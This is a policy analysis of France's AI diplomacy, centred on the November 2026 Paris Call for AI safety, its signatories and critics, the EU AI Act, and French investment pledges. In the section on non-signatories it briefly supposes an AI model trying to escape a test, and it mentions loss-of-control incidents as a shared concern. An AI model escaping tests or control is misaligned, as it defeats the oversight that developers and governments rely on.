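Governments firmly commit to offering whistleblowers secure and confidential channels through which employees and others can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation. This may prove the most useful promise in the text, since employees are often the first to know that a company has ignored a dangerous test result. But the United States, which could protect an engineer at OpenAI in San Francisco, did not sign. A French official could listen to that engineer, but could not stop the company from dismissing them or suing over a confidentiality agreement.

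### Who signed

There are two official lists of signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which appeared on 9 November, lists six states and ten companies. The Dutch government's list, published on the morning of 10 November, has nine states and nine companies.

| | Canadian page, 9 November | Dutch page, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
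| States on both lists | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six |
| Additional states | None | Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |
| Companies on both lists | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Synthesia | The same nine |
| Additional companies | Sakana AI | None |

The Canadian page describes the declaration as open to new endorsements and says an update is under way, which explains most of the difference. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom all took part in the meeting and probably endorsed the declaration a few hours after the others. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) still reported six countries on the evening of 10 November, so anyone relying on early news reports will get the number wrong. The Dutch list is the better source for states, though more may have joined since.

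Sakana AI's absence from the Dutch list is harder to explain. The Japanese company attended the Évian lunch and appears on the Canadian list. It may have withdrawn, or the omission may be a mistake.

The wording also changed on the day. In the Canadian version, the signatories call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The French and Dutch versions add "verification", meaning checks that parties do what they promised. It was a good addition, but the commitments that follow provide for such checks only in the passages on outside evaluation.

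The Canadian page also lists four civil society organisations: Bengio's research organisation LawZero, the French group SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, and the research institute Ifri. The Dutch page leaves them out, perhaps because it lists only heads of state and government and chief executives.

The nine states on the Dutch list are the eight that Business AM named as participants, plus France. Every country represented at the meeting therefore signed, except the United States.

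Britain's signature was something of a success for Macron. In February 2025 the British government had refused to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration because it lacked "practical clarity" and did not address national security, ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reported. The new text is largely about security. France praised the Call for Control, which it had not signed at its launch in September. Five of the Paris signatories (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) had backed that appeal from the start.

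### Who did not sign

The United States and China are the most important non-signatories because they have most of the world's AI computing power. Macron could cite Bessent's participation, but it did not commit Washington to anything. Trump had told the UN seven weeks earlier that he rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, so his government was unlikely to sign.

Germany, Italy and the European Union did not sign either, so Macron won over only three of the other six G7 countries. None of the five partner countries from Évian appears on the lists. Germany's absence has no public explanation and is a little strange, since Germany had joined the Call for Control and its chancellor had been at the lunch. The European Commission may have preferred not to make promises alongside companies it supervises under the AI Act.

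Google and Meta are not among the participating companies. Google's absence matters more, because its laboratory is one of the three makers of frontier models that France had invited to Évian, so the Call covers only two of them. If Google discovered that one of its models had tried to escape a test, nothing in the Call would lead it to warn OpenAI, although it might do so anyway. Meta's absence matters more for democratic debate than for frontier safety, because it owns Facebook, where the video of the fabricated coup in Paris spread.

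### The argument about voluntary promises

The sharpest criticism came from the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a Paris non-profit that provides training and does research on AI risks. Stanciuc reported that CeSIA thought the Call was too weak. She also pointed out that the companies had promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing without agreeing on any shared limits to risk.

A shared limit would apply to every company. It might, for example, forbid the release of a model with dangerous hacking abilities until independent testers had confirmed that its safeguards worked. Without such a rule, each company decides how much danger is acceptable, and a cautious company can lose customers to a less cautious one.

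CeSIA's director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, has campaigned for limits of this kind. According to his CV, he initiated the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which twelve Nobel laureates endorsed (Segerie, 2026). That appeal called on governments to agree on clear, verifiable red lines with strong enforcement by the end of 2026. The Paris Call, published seven weeks before that deadline, contains no red lines.

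CeSIA's *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* had objected that a planned loosening of the EU's rules would make AI providers judges in their own case, because they could exempt their own systems. The same objection applies to the Paris Call wherever a company may decide what is "appropriate".

Other campaigners wanted far more than limits. The group Pause IA called a march in Paris for 14 November, from the American embassy to the Chinese one, to demand a treaty that would stop the race to build more powerful AI (Boero, 2026, *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris*). Such a treaty would need the support of both governments.

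There is still a good case for a voluntary text. It took effect on the day of signing, whereas a treaty would have needed years of negotiation and then ratification by parliaments. Companies could sign it directly, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft made promises that their own government would not make for them. The text also helps outsiders hold the signatories to account. In a year, a journalist will be able to check whether the repository exists, whether each government has opened a channel for whistleblowers, and what Mistral or Anthropic has disclosed about its latest model.

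A voluntary text can also prepare the way for a law. If the signatories agree on a good test for dangerous hacking ability, a parliament will not have to invent one.

The danger is that the promises take the place of the law. A company facing a strict bill could tell legislators that it has already committed to outside testing and shutdown mechanisms, and ask them to wait and see how these work. That would be reasonable if the promises had dates. They have none, so the wait could last indefinitely, and CeSIA's criticism seems right on that point. The signatories could easily have set a date for the repository and agreed on a common definition of a serious incident.

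### What had changed since June

At Évian, Macron feared what hostile governments and criminals might do with frontier models. By November, he and the other signatories also feared what a model might do on its own. "Loss of control" is in the first commitment, and signatories want to share information about "AI control incidents," among other events. The leaders behind the Call for Control and the G7's digital ministers had already raised the same danger, so the change did not come from France alone.

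References to democracy had meanwhile disappeared from the text. The Dutch government's version contains neither "democracy" nor "democratic", and does not mention elections, disinformation or the marking of AI content. Its closest reference is to a shared responsibility to protect "citizens, businesses and institutions". A separate charter on children followed the next day. There was no separate text on marking AI content, but European law already required it.

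The framework for testing could easily have covered harm to public debate. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which is separate from the code on marking, singles out four serious risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The Paris signatories gave particular attention to the first three but left out manipulation, the risk closest to Macron's concern about democracies. Researchers can already measure how persuasive a chatbot is, so a lack of methods doesn't explain the omission. The framework could still add manipulation, because a "particular focus" on some risks does not exclude others.

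The mix of governments involved is a more likely explanation for the omission than a loss of interest by Macron, who spoke of AI's effect on democratic security in his interview with *Les Echos* that same day. Governments with very different political systems can all agree that nobody should use AI to build a biological weapon, but they would find it harder to agree on what counts as a healthy public debate. Bahrain, a monarchy that has dissolved its main opposition parties, would have had particular trouble signing a passage on that subject.

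On the day of the meeting, CNN reported that France had accused Iran of an October cyberattack on the refrigeration systems of about 700 shops, which spoiled food and caused fires, according to Open Magazine. The reports did not attribute the attack to AI, but they made Macron's warning about "real risks to our collective security" easier to believe.

The signatories included Bahrain, so they were not the group of democracies that Macron had described in June. The Paris Call also leaves out his wish to keep frontier models from authoritarian regimes. It says advanced AI should be "widely available to all" and has no clause on who should get access to American models.

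### Britain's plan for the G20

The Paris Call does not name a secretariat, a budget or a date for another meeting. No repository appears to have opened by early December, though four weeks is a short time to build one. On 2 December, Macron also gave the name "Paris call" to a separate appeal about industry, the Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness* (2026).

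The United Kingdom followed up most actively. Burnham joined the call on 9 November and thanked Macron for advancing international cooperation, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026). In 2027, the United Kingdom takes over the presidency of the G20, whose members include the United States, China, Russia and India. Burnham had told the UN in September that he would put AI at the centre of that presidency and seek common global principles and standards, as B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) reported.

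He was more specific on 30 November, when he told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that nations should unite behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The proposed agreement is called the Manchester Compact, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). It would call for incident reporting, independent safety checks and the ability for people to intervene in what AI systems do.

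All three elements have a counterpart in the Paris Call, so its signatories have already accepted much of the compact in principle. But only four of the G20's 19 countries (Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom) signed in Paris. The two that matter most, the United States and China, did not. A compact that both joined would be worth more than the Paris Call even if its wording were weaker. If they refused, Burnham would have roughly the same group of countries that Macron had.

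Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico report, describes a plan with four principles of oversight. According to the article, the plan has to reconcile American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies, and internal disagreements and a tight timetable make agreement very difficult. The "coalition of the willing" in the headline usually means a group that goes ahead without those who object.

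Britain intends to seek this international agreement before it passes a dedicated AI law, although some in Parliament want stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The Paris Call's firmest promise is to comply with standards that national authorities set or recognise, so that promise will have limited force in Britain for as long as ministers wait for the G20.

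A Liberal Democrat MP asked whether the G20 presidency would cover the security of AI models, AI-assisted cyberattacks and the protection of critical infrastructure. In a written answer to Parliament on 27 November, the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore said the government would set out its priorities after the G20 summit in Miami, which the United States is due to host in mid-December.

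## France's AI diplomacy since 2018

In March 2018, eight years before Évian, Macron told *Wired* that AI could jeopardise democracy, as Axios' *Macron on how AI will shape the future, and threaten democracy* (2018) reported. In the same interview he explained why he was spending heavily to get France into a "winner takes all" race with the United States and China. French policy has combined the two concerns ever since, though the balance between them has varied widely from year to year.

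### The 2018 strategy

On 29 March 2018, at the Collège de France in Paris, Macron promised €1.5 billion of public money for AI by 2022. He hoped to reverse a brain drain and catch up with American and Chinese technology giants, according to Pakistan Today's *France to spend $1.8 billion on AI to compete with US, China* (2018). Campus France's *Strategy on artificial intelligence* mentions another €500 million in private funding and says that Inria, the national computer science institute, would coordinate the work. The plan followed a report by the mathematician and member of parliament Villani (2018), who had led a six-month inquiry for the prime minister.

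The strategy covered talent, the spread of AI through the economy and society, and ethics. According to the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research, the strategy's research component aimed to make France the European leader in AI research.

Macron promised that algorithms used by the French government, and by companies receiving public funding, would be open and transparent. *French President* (2018), a note by the American privacy group EPIC, reported that he saw this as a core democratic principle. He was concerned about biased decisions that citizens could not understand or challenge. In 2026 he was more worried about fabricated content and hostile states as threats to democracy.

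In November 2018, Macron addressed the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Paris. He contrasted a Californian internet, dominated by private companies, with a Chinese one under state control, and wanted Europe to offer a third way (Macron, 2018, *IGF 2018 Speech by French President Emmanuel Macron*). The Global Partnership on AI grew out of French and Canadian plans from the same year. The platform of democracies Macron announced at Évian has a similar logic, but by then he needed the Californian companies to take part.

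### France and the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, mainly to regulate particular uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the European Parliament also wanted duties for companies that develop general-purpose models. France resisted, and in November 2023, when the negotiations were almost over, it joined Germany and Italy in proposing that these developers follow codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first.

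The three governments argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. They also feared that strict rules would hurt Europe's few model developers before they could grow. Mistral, then seven months old, made much the same argument. Cédric O, Macron's digital minister until 2022, was one of its advisers. That connection drew wide criticism, but it does not prove that Mistral wrote French policy. Germany also had its own developer to protect, Aleph Alpha.

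The main argument against the French position was that a law covering only the uses of AI would make companies responsible for faults that only the model's developer could find. A small company that builds a medical assistant on someone else's model, for example, cannot inspect the model's training data or repair its weaknesses.

In December 2023, negotiators on the EU's AI Act settled on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most capable. Macron complained within days that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer produce, but France approved the law with the other governments in February 2024. GZERO Media traces the country's business-friendly turn on AI to late 2023.

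Pressure to loosen the EU's AI Act continued after its adoption. In July 2025, Mistral's Arthur Mensch joined the heads of Airbus, ASML and dozens of other European companies in asking for a two-year pause. That November, France and Germany called for a one-year delay to the rules for high-risk AI. The EU eventually postponed most of those rules by 16 months, four months more than the two governments had requested. The rules for general-purpose models kept their original dates.

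### What the Act requires of model developers

Since 2 August 2025, a company that puts a new general-purpose model on the European market has had four basic duties:

- keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do
- have a policy for complying with copyright law, including requests from authors and publishers to keep their work out of training data
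- publish a summary of the content used for training

Developers who release a model under a free and open licence, with its parameters and information about how it works, are exempt from the first two. This helps Mistral, which publishes many of its models. Models on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply.

The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that they could do serious damage across the Union. The law presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with 120 billion parameters, trained on 14 trillion tokens, would need

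6 × (1.2 × 10¹¹) × (1.4 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.01 × 10²⁵

and would just cross the line. Its developer would have to notify the Commission, test the model (including with deliberate attacks), reduce the risks it found, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The open-licence exemption does not apply to these models. A company can contest the classification, and the Commission can also designate a model below the line.

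For the first year, the Commission could not fine a company that ignored these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in Europe or have it withdrawn. As under the marking rules, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined 15% of it, so the ceiling is much higher relative to turnover for a small developer.

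Macron called for regulation at Évian less than seven weeks before the European Commission gained powers over the kind of AI developer that France had wanted to leave to codes of conduct. These powers resemble what Anthropic asked for in June, when it objected to an American order that came with only verbal evidence. The EU AI Act sets out the grounds for acting against a model and gives the company a right to respond before it is fined. The Act also covers part of Macron's concern about democracy, since its list of systemic risks includes harm to democratic processes, and the 2025 code of practice calls for developers to examine harmful manipulation.

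The EU AI Act cannot achieve everything Macron called for. It governs the European market, so it cannot stop an American company from selling a model to an authoritarian government elsewhere, or require the US government to let French hospitals use one. But it is binding, unlike the measures that came out of Évian and the Paris Call.

### The Paris summit of February 2025

Macron hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with Narendra Modi as co-host. It was the third in a series that Britain started at Bletchley Park in 2023 to discuss the dangers of frontier models. France widened the agenda to include innovation and economic opportunity. The News International's *Macron beats French investment drum ahead of AI summit* lists ethical AI, accessible AI and European sovereignty over the technology among the official aims, and says the announcements before the summit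 could have been mistaken for Macron's annual investor conference.

The largest pledge was €109 billion of investment in AI in France. *Paris AI Summit*, a briefing by the law firm Bird & Bird, says the money was to come from private companies, French and foreign, and that the government had identified 35 sites for data centres. The Edge Singapore reported that a fund from the United Arab Emirates would put €30–50 billion into a data-centre campus and that Brookfield, a Canadian asset manager, would invest €20 billion over five years. Together, these two investments made up 46–64% of the total.

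Macron used the summit to promote Europe as well as France. In a speech quoted by French Tech Journal, he called it "a wake-up call for our European strategy". He also wanted simpler rules. According to Fortune (2025), the gathering mostly made Europe's weak position in AI painfully obvious.

The most detailed criticism of the Paris summit's handling of safety came from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by RUSI, a London defence institute. He wrote that the organisers had removed discussion of risk almost entirely. Participants had to arrange their own sessions on security threats and company safety plans in hotels around Paris, and talks about the new International AI Safety Report took place in a back room. The opening address dismissed existential risk as science fiction. He also found little discussion of present-day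 harms, which weakens the defence that France was only shifting attention from distant dangers to current ones.

The summit's declaration was vague and contained few firm commitments, but neither the United States nor Britain would sign it. Britain wanted more on security and practical governance. According to a report in *The Times* cited by Ó hÉigeartaigh, the United States had insisted that the text not mention existential risk, AI's environmental effects or the United Nations. Many observers thought that language on diversity and inclusion had also put the Americans off. Vice-President JD Vance told the delegates that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and criticised countries that wanted burdensome rules.

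China, India and the European Union signed. France therefore had wide support for a weak text, but the two leading Western countries in frontier AI rejected it.

Ó hÉigeartaigh recommended dealing with security in a separate process, limited to the most advanced models. He expected a narrow focus to make American support easier to get, and thought a major incident might change governments' minds. The Paris Call of November 2026 closely resembles what he recommended. It came after several incidents and won over Britain, but the United States still did not sign.

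### A change of tone in Delhi

India hosted the next summit in February 2026, after the coup video and the outcry over Grok. In Delhi, Macron defended European AI rules and promised to protect children.

Bombourg (2026), in *Week 8*, a newsletter on European technology, described Macron's Paris and Delhi speeches as two different strategies, with a dramatically different tone in Delhi. In Paris, Macron wanted France to be the "world's No. 3 in AI", advertised its nuclear electricity with the slogan "plug, baby, plug!" and pushed for a softer AI Act.

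How much the policy had changed is less clear. Macron had addressed investors in one speech and an international audience worried about Grok in the other. Three months before Delhi, his government had called for delaying part of the AI Act, and four months after Delhi, the EU's governments approved a longer delay. Macron could consistently defend the law abroad and loosen it at home if he liked its principles but found its paperwork excessive, so the Delhi speech is weak evidence that France wanted stricter rules.

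### Announced sums and money spent

Macron kept seeking investment as he became more concerned about risks. On 1 June 2026, just over two weeks before the lunch at Évian, he hosted the ninth Choose France summit at Versailles. More than 200 business leaders from about 50 countries attended, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Choose France 2026* (2026). Companies pledged €93 billion, much of it for AI and data centres. Macron called the pledges "confirmed investments" and compared them with a total of €87 billion over the previous eight years, according to Brussels Signal's *France lands record €93 billion in foreign investment* (2026).

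The biggest pledge came from the Japanese group SoftBank, which plans to invest up to €75 billion in 5 gigawatts of data centre capacity. *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the first phase at about €45 billion for 3.1 gigawatts in Hauts-de-France, the country's northernmost region. If the €93 billion includes SoftBank's maximum, the other 70 projects total only €18 billion. That is still above the average of about €11 billion for earlier editions, but the record would depend on SoftBank carrying out its whole plan.

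| Announcement | Sum | Source of the money | What the sum represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| National strategy, March 2018 | €1.5 billion | French state | Public spending promised by 2022 |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | €109 billion | Private companies | Investment plans, some spread over several years |
| Choose France, June 2026 | €93 billion | Private companies | Pledges for 71 projects |
| SoftBank, within Choose France | Up to €75 billion | SoftBank | A maximum, with about €45 billion in the first phase |
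| European companies' projects, December 2026 | More than €3 billion | About 80 companies | The value of some 30 projects |
| European AI laboratory, December 2026 | More than €1 billion | Companies and governments | Starting funds, including €800 million of private money over five years |

None of these sums is money already spent, and even "confirmed" can mean only that a company has confirmed its intention to invest. Adding the sums together would be misleading, since an investor may count the same project twice. A data centre needs land, permits, a grid connection and usually a customer before its owner commits most of the money. A large part of the cost is chips, which France would have to import.

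What gets built will depend largely on electricity. Drawing 5 gigawatts around the clock for a year would use about 44 terawatt-hours, roughly a tenth of what France now consumes. France has a surplus of nuclear power, so the plan is not absurd, but other industries want that surplus too. The government expects the €93 billion to create more than 15,600 jobs, which is few for the money, at almost €6 million per job.

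Stanciuc also notes, following Bloomberg, that Macron does not control much of the money and infrastructure his plan depends on, which matters for independence as well as growth. If a French bank had been running Fable 5 in a Japanese-owned data centre near Lille on 12 June, it would have lost access that evening like everyone else, because the American government's order applied to the model, not the data centre.

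### The December push for European investment

Macron's next initiative targeted this dependence. On 2 December he and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, co-chaired a meeting at the Élysée, according to the Élysée's *Sommet des Tech Creators* (2026). Eight industrial groups agreed to work together: Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. Yehaiten (2026) reports in *Intelligence artificielle* that Mistral and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, will create European computing capacity for advanced models. ASML is a large shareholder in Mistral.

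The Élysée projected that the industrial projects could add up to €150 billion a year to European GDP by 2030–2035. Separately, about 80 European companies presented some 30 projects worth more than €3 billion.

The same day, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). It will be an open, non-profit laboratory for research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs too much computing power for universities, according to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). A year earlier, a group of researchers had made a similar proposal that mid-sized economies should pool computers, data and talent because the alternative was "dependence and weakness", according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025).

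The participating governments plan to give the laboratory 100 million hours a year on GPUs, the chips that train AI models. That equals about 11,400 chips running continuously. If each chip and its cooling needed 2 kilowatts, SoftBank's planned 5 gigawatts could power 2.5 million chips, more than 200 times as many. The laboratory might still find a better way to build AI, which is its purpose, but it will not match the leading American companies in scale. AMD, one of its founding private partners, is an American chipmaker. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory is expected to start work in the second quarter of 2027.

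The next day, at a business conference in Paris, Macron called for more public and private investment in AI, according to Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026). He also said that companies that stopped hiring young people because a model could replace them were guilty of "stupidity", according to Stanciuc's *Macron says refusing to hire young people because of AI is ‘stupidity’* (2026). He was advising employers rather than proposing a rule, and argued that they would need those juniors as experienced staff in ten years.

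### Growing risks or a constant aim

One explanation of this record is that France moved from promoting AI to regulating it as the risks grew, and the timing fits quite well. At the Paris summit in February 2025, people who wanted to discuss dangerous models had to book hotel rooms to do so. Twenty-one months later, Macron invited them to the Élysée to discuss loss of control. The coup video, the Grok scandal and models that could find serious flaws in software all appeared between the two meetings.

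The explanation accounts less well for Macron's choice of instruments. The measures he promoted in 2026 were mostly voluntary or undefined, while his government supported delays to the one binding law it had. The delayed rules cover things like hiring software, though, and someone who fears cyberattacks by frontier models can consistently consider those rules less urgent. Macron also kept promoting investment while calling for regulation, announcing €93 billion in pledges in the same month as his call at Évian.

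The other explanation is that France has sought influence and independence throughout, and has used regulation when it served those goals. In 2018 Macron wanted to catch up with the Americans and the Chinese. In 2023, rules on general-purpose models threatened a promising French company, and France opposed them. By June 2026 the best models were American, and Washington had just switched two of them off. So common rules would have given France some say over products it does not make.

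This explanation accounts for more of the record, but it could account for almost anything. It can explain French opposition to a rule as protecting industry and French support as seeking influence. It also fits some of Macron's actions poorly. Data centres financed from Japan, Canada and the Emirates bring computing power to France without making it very independent. Protecting children from chatbots wins votes and friends but gives France little control over frontier AI.

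### What Mistral stands to gain or lose

A better test of whether France's policy was designed for Mistral or for public safety is to compare it with the company's interests. Mistral gains from investment in European computing power, public buyers who prefer European technology, and customers who fear losing access to American models. Strict rules that apply only to the largest models would also help Mistral, as long as its own models stay below the size threshold and its rivals' models exceed it.

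If Macron's investments succeed, however, Mistral will train larger models and face the same duties as OpenAI with much less money for compliance. It could lose even more from restrictions on open-weight models, since customers value being able to run its models on their own computers. It would also suffer if the American companies wrote the common standards, as Mensch warned after the lunch.

French policy has usually suited Mistral, including the resistance of 2023, the requests for delay, the support for open source and the December alliance. The clearest exception is Macron's response to the June directive. He pressed Trump to restore access to Anthropic's best models, even though their suspension was excellent publicity for a European competitor. He evidently thought that French banks and hospitals needed the best defences available, whoever made them. Mistral also signed the Paris Call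 and so accepted outside testing "where appropriate", but that promise is voluntary and too loosely worded to commit the company to much.

France seems to have sought independence and influence more consistently than security, while the growing risks of AI explain why security became so prominent in 2026. This conclusion would be weaker if France had supported a binding rule that burdened a French developer, such as compulsory testing before the release of any powerful open-weight model, but there is no public sign that it has.

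Macron cannot stand for a third consecutive term in April 2027, so his successor will decide how much of his AI diplomacy to continue. At a discussion of AI policy in early December, the presidential candidates broadly agreed that France must prepare for economic and social upheaval. They clashed over how to achieve technological sovereignty and over Europe's role in it, according to Euronews' *France's AI crossroads* (2026).
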